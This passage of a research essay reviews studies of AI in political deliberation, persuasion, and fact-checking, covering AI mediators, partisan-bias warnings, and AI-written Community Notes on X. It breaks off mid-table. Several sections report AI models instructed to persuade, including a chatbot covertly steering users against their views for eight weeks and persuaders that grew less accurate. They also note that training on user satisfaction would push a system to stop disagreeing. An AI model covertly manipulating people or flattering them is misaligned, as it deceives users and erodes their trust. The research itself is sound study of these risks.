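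Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users, provides some evidence for this worry. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement and found that none was best both at representing everyone's views and at giving a policymaker something to act on. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and AI models did the judging.

When the platform's AI agents wrote opinions using only what they had stored about their users, the opinions resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A mediator given such opinions might find common ground that came from the models rather than the people.

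Sætra's last objection is that people who think a machine is neutral may trust the mediator too much and examine its statements less carefully. Tessler and colleagues worry more that people will reject an algorithm's work even when it is good. Both could happen in the same town, with one party deferring to the summary and the other refusing to read it. The essay suggests showing participants how the system predicts they would vote and letting them correct the prediction, so that trust depends on something they can check. It also warns that people might misstate their opinions to sway the result, and questions whether people would trust such a system enough for it to "withstand political contestation". The experiments couldn't test this, because nobody had a reason to attack the system.

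### An AI that only asks questions

An AI can also prepare people to talk to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that asks people about their views before a group discussion. It prompts them to separate what they know from what they assume and to imagine how an opponent might reason. It is instructed to stay neutral and not to push anyone to change their mind. Because it never writes a group statement, it can't steer the group through a draft.

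The researchers recruited 1,465 Americans, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group held an anonymous text discussion, without AI, about one of three proposals: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, others spent the time writing answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

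The researchers scored the discussions on how well people gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no difference. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

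The benefit was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed, and was not detectable in groups without opposing views. This is promising for political discussion, although the researchers grouped people by their stance on the proposal, not by party.

The chatbot also made people slightly more empathetic toward their opponents, and better at understanding their reasons, than writing alone did. Most of this advantage over the other participants disappeared once everyone had taken part in a discussion. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had given people some of the benefits of a conversation with opponents in advance.

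The results on steering are reassuring because all three sets of participants had moved by similar amounts and in the same directions by the end. Before the discussion, 30 percent of people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the proposal, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. But even people who had no contact with AI turned against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements on average, so a one-way shift like those in the British assembly can come from discussion alone.

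The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so people who had just talked to it may have picked up a style of argument that it rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes a learned style less likely to explain the whole effect.

### Who would take part?

All of these experiments paid people to take part, but a real consultation depends on volunteers. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the stage before anyone joins by surveying 1,850 people in Germany. They used quotas to match the adult population and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarizing comments, checking facts or flagging disruptive behavior. The descriptions attributed three tasks, chosen at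 random for each person, to AI and the other three to human moderators.

| | Human moderators | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected a good discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

This drop, the AI penalty, was clear for tasks that researchers consider especially suitable for AI, such as summarizing comments and combining opinions. For fact-checking, people rated AI about as highly as they rated human moderators.

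The researchers asked 761 people who had no interest in at least one of the AI-run discussions to explain why. Distrust or fear of AI was the reason for 45 percent, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers into categories.)

The penalty varied with people's attitudes to AI. On a seven-point scale of interest in taking part, the estimated effect of replacing human moderators with AI is roughly

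−0.30 + 0.07*b* − 0.13*r* + 0.10*h* + 0.03*e*.

Here *b* is how much benefit a person expects AI to bring to society, *r* is how much risk they see in it, *h* is how readily they attribute human qualities to it, and *e* is how often they use it. Each is measured in points above or below the average. A person who is average on all four loses 0.30 points of interest. Someone two points above average on risk, and average on the rest, loses 0.56 points, while someone two points below loses 0.04. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Since the researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, changing someone's opinion of AI's risks might not change their interest by this much.

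Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their result seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine's success, and suggest that people may become more supportive after experiencing AI mediation. Both findings can be true, since people might like the system if they tried it, but many would never try it. However, their experiment measured stated interest in a hypothetical event, so it can't show how many people would actually stay away.

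If AI put off people on both sides equally, a consultation would be smaller but not more lopsided. In the German evidence, people with strong party attachments were neither more nor less interested in taking part overall, but this doesn't show whether supporters of one party react worse to AI than supporters of another.

In the United States, attitudes to AI do differ by party, so the penalty might too. Imagine a town with 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, in which 47 percent of each would join a discussion with human moderators. If using AI lowers that share by 12 percentage points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans, 350 Democrats and 440 Republicans would join, and Democrats would make up 44 percent of participants instead of half. Democrats are now the more pessimistic party about AI companies and about AI in government, which may surprise people who associate distrust of AI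 with complaints about "woke" chatbots. An experiment like the German one could show whether the penalty differs by party if it reported the results for Democrats and Republicans separately.

Americans in general seem no keener than Germans. Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025), in *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, asked half of a sample of 1,001 adults about ways to engage with elected officials. Only 31 percent said they would be likely to use an AI chatbot on an official's website, while 61 percent said they would be likely to attend an in-person town hall with an independent moderator. Just 21 percent thought a chatbot would be an effective way for members of Congress to hear from people like them. Such a chatbot differs from a mediator because it takes the official's place in the conversation. In the other half of the sample, 65 percent said they would be likely to use a website where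 people post comments and vote on other people's.

### Consultations in Kentucky and across the country

Warren County's consultation was much closer to that kind of website than to a chatbot. Residents used the voting platform Pol.is, and Sensemaker processed their 3,940 ideas only after voting closed, according to Apolitical. A resident who distrusted AI could vote without interacting with it, which may have kept any AI penalty small.

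The organizers also had a local consultancy work with about 100 community leaders before the website opened, rather than relying on people's trust in software to bring them in. In a guide, Jigsaw advises others to find people who can connect different interest groups and build trust among them. Participants cast an average of about 131 votes each, based on the totals in the county's public report, *We Asked. You answered*. Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

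Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* comes closest to measuring trust. It reports that 83 percent of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Google sells the technology, so it had an interest in a good result. The question was also about the plan, and someone who distrusted the AI could still expect a better plan because thousands of neighbors had contributed. The single figure for all residents also doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats felt the same way.

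The Kentucky project inspired a national one called We the People, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. Jigsaw ran it with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organization founded by Scott Rasmussen. More than 2,400 people, drawn from every congressional district, discussed freedom and equality online. They answered in their own words, responded to other people's ideas and voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations. AI was therefore much more visible than in Warren County. Choosing people from every district guaranteed geographic spread and probably meant that both parties were well represented.

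The organizers reported very favorable reactions. The Napolitan Institute (2025) said that 94 percent of participants felt represented in the conversation. Nearly 80 percent felt they better understood other people's points of view, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Semafor that the share who felt heard by their fellow Americans rose from 40 to 68 percent after an hour.

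If 94 percent felt represented, many people in both parties must have been satisfied, unless the sample was extremely lopsided. But the topic helped, because most Americans value freedom and equality in the abstract and disagree about what they require, for example on abortion or taxes. Gun control would have been a harder test of the method. In April 2026, the institute released a declaration of 27 shared ideals that AI had helped synthesize from the answers, and Rasmussen took it as a sign that the country is less polarized than it looks, according to Power 107's *AI polling*.

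Feeling heard is also different from trusting the AI. The work-target experiment from 1990 showed that people think a procedure is fairer when they can speak, even if nothing they say can change the outcome. Participants in We the People might have felt just as well heard if human moderators had run the conversation. To find out what the AI contributed, the organizers could have randomly assigned some people to human moderators and compared how Democrats and Republicans in each group rated the summary.

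## Does AI persuade less when people think it is partisan?

Americans who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds 28 percent less after talking to it than Americans who had read nothing. This supports the view that AI needs the trust of both parties, though a skeptic could point out that 72 percent of the effect remained. How much the reduction matters depends on how much AI changes people's minds in the first place, and on whether they talk to it about politics at all.

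### How far a conversation with AI moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. About 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

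The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

Another British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from writing more, with 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether participants felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were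 false. Most of AI's effect also wore off, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

An AI can persuade people even if they don't think it is neutral. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Science in Poland reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved potential Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. These shifts are small, but about four times as large as those from traditional political advertising.

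People seldom have conversations like these in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. Four in ten of these voters never came across the argument, and the rest usually got only a brief mention. Other voters used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

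Participants rated the open persuader 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. This means a typical person who talked to the open persuader rated it as more biased than about 90 percent of the comparison group rated their chatbot. Yet the open persuader was by far the more persuasive of the two versions that argued about basic income. Perceived bias therefore doesn't prevent persuasion, though the open persuader might have changed people's views even more if they had thought it fair. The perceived bias also had little to do with party, since basic income has supporters in both parties.

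### Warning people that ChatGPT favors the other party

People who already distrust AI differ from others in many ways, so researchers have to create suspicion to measure its effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did so with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about one of these beliefs. The model was told to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

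Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general notice that AI systems may have biases, which their developers try to reduce
- a light warning that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of material that favors the other party
- a strong warning that added details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

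In the strong warning, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticized their party on economic policy. All of this was true, so an opponent could honestly portray the same company as an ally of either party.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
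|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| General notice | about 1.17 | 2% (could easily be chance) |
| Light party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong party warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning probably reduced persuasion by between 16 and 40 percent. It had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34.4 percent of those who saw a blank screen gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who read the strong warning, a reduction of more than a third. The loss of persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could be due to chance.

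These results seem to conflict with a strict reading of Lupia and McCubbins's model, in which a listener ignores a speaker who is more likely than not to be working against her. ChatGPT remained mostly as persuasive when people were warned that it favored the other party. One explanation is that ChatGPT gave reasons, unlike the speaker in the model. Another is that the warnings were too mild to convince anyone that ChatGPT was more likely than not to be working against them. The warnings referred to "subtle biases" that the system "might inadvertently reflect", and a Republican could fully believe this and still expect ChatGPT to be honest about trade deficits.

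The 28 percent may also understate the loss. Everyone in the study talked to ChatGPT about the belief, so nobody knows how much agreement would have fallen without a conversation. It would probably have fallen a little, because the researchers selected people who had given fairly strong answers, and such answers tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again. If this drift accounted for 0.30 of the fall in each group, ChatGPT's own effect would be 0.90 without a warning and 0.56 with the strong one, a loss of 38 percent.

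Participants weren't always wrong to resist persuasion. The prompt relied on GPT-4.1 to determine what economists agree on, and statements such as "buying American makes the country wealthier" involve more than a single fact.

### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison considered three ways in which a warning might work. People might stop making an effort, dismiss the AI's evidence out of hand, or argue with it. Word counts measured effort. For dismissiveness and argumentativeness, the researchers had an AI model read conversations two at a time and pick the one in which the human showed more of the trait. Each of the 2,010 usable conversations went through about 60 such comparisons, and a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores. In simplified form, if conversations A and B have scores *a* and *b*,

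probability that the judge picks A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

With equal scores the probability is 50 percent, and if A scores one point higher it is 73 percent.

People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of making less effort or becoming more dismissive, although the dismissiveness scores were less reliable.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think partisan loyalty is the most likely reason, because people tend to look for counterarguments when a conclusion seems to come from the other side. But a careful person with no party loyalty would also question a source more closely after learning it might be biased. If loyalty were the whole explanation, the warnings should have had more effect on strong partisans and on people who intensely dislike the other party. The study found no clear sign of this, but it was too small to rule out such a difference.

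People who argue with the AI instead of leaving the conversation give it a chance to answer their objections. These conversations ended after three rounds, and longer ones might have restored some of the lost persuasion or made people more resistant.

### Suspicion without a party

The warnings may have had an effect because they suggested that ChatGPT had a motive, and mentioning a party may be only one way to suggest that. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their view on a political issue. The warning mentioned no party, but it reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent. In one of the two experiments, also telling some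 participants which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

The warning about manipulation reduced persuasion by more than the warning about party, but the two studies differ too much in scale, topic and initial amount of persuasion to say which warning is stronger. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, opinion moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning, and the warning about party reduced that by about 2. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning about manipulation reduced persuasion by 0.34 points out of 4, equivalent to 8.5 out of 100.

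The comparison helps explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice had no effect. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an earlier version of their paper, the notice reassured people at least as much as it warned them, describing ChatGPT's training data as diverse and its responses as designed for balance. People seem to discount AI more when they think it wants something from them than when they hear that it is imperfect.

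Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI, whereas the strong party warning had the side effect of slightly reducing trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations. It isn't surprising that this drop extended beyond ChatGPT, because the party warning was about "large language models like ChatGPT".

Another experiment seems to contradict this. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city budget. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. The AI swayed people who noticed its bias about as much as people who didn't.

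The most likely explanation is timing. The researchers asked about bias at the end, after the AI's arguments had already had their effect, while the other studies warned people beforehand. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have been paying closer attention to the arguments. If timing is the reason, a label that people read before they start will protect them more than their own ability to spot bias as they go.

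However, a warning can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were resisting a model instructed to be truthful, so their suspicion mainly preserved beliefs that most economists think are wrong. The same suspicion would be useful against the fact-heavy but less accurate persuaders in the British experiments. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

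### Would years of party messaging do more?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read one message from researchers with no stake in the matter and answered questions about it within minutes. In real politics, people would repeatedly hear the accusation that AI is partisan from party leaders and friendly news outlets.

Earlier research on policy information gives some idea of what might happen with AI. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, recent studies found that information was just as persuasive when people also learned that their party disagreed with it. But in a 2025 experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the effect of information fell from 6 percentage points to 3 when Jin Woo Kim first stirred up participants' party loyalties and then presented the information rudely. DiGiuseppe and Robison suspect that the politics of AI could become similarly hostile if anger over lost jobs and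 new data centers gives politicians a reason to attack the industry.

Republicans offer a rough test of how repeated claims of bias affect ChatGPT's persuasiveness. They had been hearing about "woke AI" long before the study began, and those who saw a blank screen instead of a warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT still changed their minds. The test is weak because most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the complaints had evidently not reached everyone.

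Familiarity with AI may also weaken the effect of the messaging. In the four weeks before Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. People who use AI every day can weigh a politician's accusation against their own experience, though getting good travel plans from a chatbot is very weak evidence of how it handles a political topic such as taxes.

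The largest loss of influence might come from people who stop discussing politics with AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the strong warning reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions by 0.20 standard deviations. Suppose years of messaging made each conversation 28 percent less persuasive and also led half of a party's supporters to stop discussing politics with AI. If those who stopped had been as persuadable as those who continued, AI's total influence on the party would fall to 0.72 × 0.5 = 36 percent of its former level. An experiment in which everyone talks to a chatbot can measure only the drop in persuasiveness per conversation.

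### A chatbot with a party of its own

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, made the chatbot's politics explicit. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their opinion. Participants then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. People expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. Kim and colleagues predicted that a chatbot that did the opposite would weaken the connection people make between party and opinion.

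The researchers measured affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The table compares each chatbot with one from the participant's own party that agreed with the participant.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Satisfaction with the discussion (five-point scale) | Trust in AI |
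|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The unexpected pairings reduced polarization in different ways. An opponent who agreed with people made them feel warmer toward the other party, while an ally who disagreed mostly made them feel cooler toward their own, which some people would not consider an improvement. The effect of an opponent who disagreed disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. None of the chatbots made people's own opinions detectably more moderate or more extreme, and at least four weeks later nearly all the effects on polarization had disappeared.

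The two unexpected chatbots also reduced trust the most. Kim and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a chatbot's party and its opinions undermines confidence in it. This result was exploratory, and it depends on the comparison with a chatbot that shared a participant's party and agreed with everything she said. That chatbot may have raised her trust in AI. If so, some of the apparent loss is the absence of flattery. The study had no chatbot without a party, so it can't show whether people accept disagreement more easily from a source that claims no party.

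The study gives developers a reason to be wary of giving a chatbot a Republican persona for Republicans and a Democratic one for Democrats. People were least satisfied with a chatbot that shared their party but disagreed with them, and their trust in AI fell about twice as much as it did when a chatbot from the opposing party disagreed. Kydd's work on mediation suggests that people believe unwelcome advice more readily when it comes from someone on their own side. But Kydd's adviser really does want what the listener wants, while a chatbot with an assigned party only imitates an ally, and people may have sensed this.

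### Challenging people who can leave

A system that checks claims or reviews official decisions will sometimes have to tell people they are wrong. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that users will rate it lower for this even when the conversation goes well. The researchers scored participants' messages on seven features, including how closely they responded to the chatbot and how much they elaborated. People talking to an opponent who disagreed scored highest but were among the least satisfied. A developer who used satisfaction ratings to improve such a system would gradually train it to stop disagreeing.

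Companies have a similar incentive. Velez and colleagues' stealthy chatbot rarely raised its subject. People used it as much as the ordinary one and trusted it about equally, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. Their reluctance is a welcome check on manipulation, but people might be just as reluctant to recommend or keep using a chatbot that raised unwelcome facts.

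A public agency is less exposed to this pressure because its staff have to read the AI's reports and can't cancel a subscription. But the agency still answers to voters, who may object to the AI even if the staff don't. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people how far policymakers, such as members of Congress, should use AI to learn about subjects outside their expertise. The strong warning reduced support for this by 0.24 standard deviations, which put the average person who had read it at about the 41st percentile of those who had read nothing. This was more than twice the drop in people's trust in AI chatbots. A member of Congress might therefore find an AI's analysis convincing and still hesitate to cite it in public.

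## Can AI fact-checks and news summaries win agreement from both sides?

On X, left-leaning and centrist volunteers rate AI-written fact-checks higher than human-written ones, and right-leaning volunteers rate the two about equally. AI can therefore write fact-checks that many people on both sides accept. But X shows a fact-check only after volunteers who usually disagree have rated it helpful, and most fact-checks, including many accurate ones, never meet that requirement.

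### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Volunteers in X's Community Notes program rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then applies a bridging algorithm, a ranking method that favors content approved by people who usually disagree. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm models each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = *m* + *r* + *h* + (*v* × *n*).

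Here *m* is the average across all ratings, *r* is how generous the rater tends to be, and *h* is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *v*, by the note's viewpoint, *n*. If negative numbers stand for the left, a left-leaning rater and a left-leaning note give a positive product, so the model predicts a higher rating simply because their viewpoints match. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. The product accounts for approval that viewpoints can explain, and only the remaining approval raises *h*.

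*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the threshold for showing a note as *h* = 0.40. According to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), X uses variants of the algorithm for some topics and for places where the program is new.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes as helpful or not. Every left-leaning rater has a viewpoint of −1, and every right-leaning rater has a viewpoint of 1. Nobody is unusually generous, and the average across all ratings is 0.18.

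| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 60% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 20% | 60% |
| Average over all 100 raters | 76% | 60% |
| Average with the two sides counted equally | 55% | 60% |
| Helpfulness (*h*) | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but B comes out ahead when both sides count equally. The model fits A's ratings by giving it a viewpoint of −0.35. The predicted rating for A is then 0.18 + 0.37 + 0.35 = 0.90 from a left-leaning rater and 0.18 + 0.37 − 0.35 = 0.20 from a right-leaning one. Only B reaches the threshold of 0.40, so X would show only B.

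Each right-leaning rater in this example has four times the influence of a left-leaning one. If one right-leaning rater turned against B, its helpfulness would drop to 0.395 and X would not show it. Four left-leaning raters would have to turn against B to have the same effect.

The real algorithm estimates viewpoints from incomplete ratings, so it doesn't balance the sides this exactly. It also favors a high average across the sides, whereas maximum equal approval favors a small gap between them. In principle, it could rank a note that pleases everyone on the left and 30 percent of the right above note B. To prevent this, X has a separate filter that blocks notes whose support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

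X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale closely matches the left-right divide. But two raters can share a political position and still differ in how much they trust public health agencies or mainstream news. A single scale can't represent this second disagreement separately, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) investigates whether the algorithm misses it.

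Until February 2022, X showed notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, so raters mostly from one side could get a note shown. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after X switched to the bridging algorithm, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the switch, contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent. Contributors may have adapted to the new rule, since X told them about it and rewards ratings that match a note's eventual status. Other things on the platform also changed in those months, but the result was similar among people who contributed in both periods.

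### AI writers on X

Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been writing Community Notes on X. X labels these notes as AI-written, and the same human volunteers rate them. By May 2026, eight bots were writing half of all Community Notes, according to a report that Li and Bakker cite.

Li and Bakker built and tested their own AI note writer. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 36 percent of posts, usually because they didn't seem misleading. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

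| Raters | Average rating of human notes (0 to 100) | Average rating of AI notes (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75 | 85 |
| Centrist | 79 | 88 |
| Right-leaning | 73 | 74 |

These averages are estimates that allow for some raters being more generous than others. Li and Bakker also estimated how the AI's advantage varies with a rater's exact viewpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is roughly

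0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*².

By the formula, raters at the political center (*v* = 0) score the AI's notes about 10 points out of 100 higher than the human notes. Raters well to the left (*v* = −0.7) score the AI's notes 7 points higher, while those equally far to the right score the human notes 5 points higher. A single curve fitted to everyone can be inaccurate at the political extremes, but committed conservatives may well prefer notes written by people.

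The AI's choice of sources may be part of the reason. It cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9 percent. People cited Reuters in 1.6 percent of their notes and Snopes in 0.7 percent, and they linked to other posts on X more often than the AI did. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes citing higher-quality sources tend to get more polarized ratings. If many conservatives distrust the outlets that researchers rate as reliable, citing those outlets could raise a note's ratings on the left but lower them on the right. Li and Bakker didn't test this explanation.

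Raters can also tag a note with reasons for their rating. Of those who faulted an AI note, 15 percent called it argumentative or biased, compared with 22 percent for human notes. But 37 percent said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26 percent for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

Although the AI's notes were rated higher, X showed only 13 percent of them to the public, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. One reason is that the AI's notes usually came later, because AI accounts can write about a post only after enough users have flagged it. The median AI note collected 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the algorithm pulls the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Late notes therefore score lower even if they are just as good. When Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness using only ratings from volunteers who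 had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

The R Street Institute's figures seem to contradict this, but they compare all AI notes with all human notes, while Li and Bakker compared notes on the same set of posts. R Street found that X had shown 18.0 percent of the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. On political topics, the figures were 15.8 and 5.7 percent. Human notes in Li and Bakker's sample did twice as well as human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI's lead in R Street's figures comes from writing about posts that already had people's attention.

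Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft notes that volunteers help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made these notes more helpful. Yet X showed only 1.8 percent of these joint notes, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. Half of the joint notes had five raters or fewer. The volunteers who took part were more politically polarized than those who rated other notes, and about 5 percent of their suggestions simply objected to the use of AI.

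People may also write better notes together when they don't know each other's party. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues had 432 Democrats and Republicans write notes alone and then revise them in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, experts rated the joint notes 0.76 points higher than the individual ones when partners' affiliations were hidden, but only 0.16 points higher when partners could see them.

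### Asking Grok or Perplexity

Many people on X ask a chatbot to check a post instead of waiting for a note. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search tool with its own account on X. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

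Since Grok's users lean Republican and Perplexity's lean Democratic, disagreements between the bots could divide the parties. When both bots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one called the claim true and the other false.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0 percent of the time, so a bot's disagreement with them was not necessarily an error. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly came closer to the fact-checkers than the bot on X did. These results are from 2025, and newer models are probably more accurate. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok had trouble with fast-moving events at the time.

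Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, even though Grok's users lean Republican. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) report in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* that Community Notes also flags Republicans' posts about twice as often as Democrats'. These gaps don't by themselves show bias, since one party may share more false claims than the other.

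In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues also report an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently. There was no such split when they knew it came from Perplexity. An AI's brand can therefore make responses to a fact-check partisan, and a less politically charged brand can avoid this.

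Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, described a working paper on this by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. It found that in the three months after Grok began answering questions on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend. If people prefer Grok's answers to notes, they get a faster check but give up the agreement between opponents that a note requires.

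### Following a checker from the other side

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tests whether people reject corrections from a politically opposed AI. The researchers built one chatbot that searched left-leaning outlets such as MSNBC and Mother Jones, and another that searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. They instructed each to reflect its side's principles. They didn't tell participants that the bots were liberal or conservative, but they named some of the outlets, and most participants worked out which side each bot was on.

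Across the two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about the headlines, and rated their trust again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
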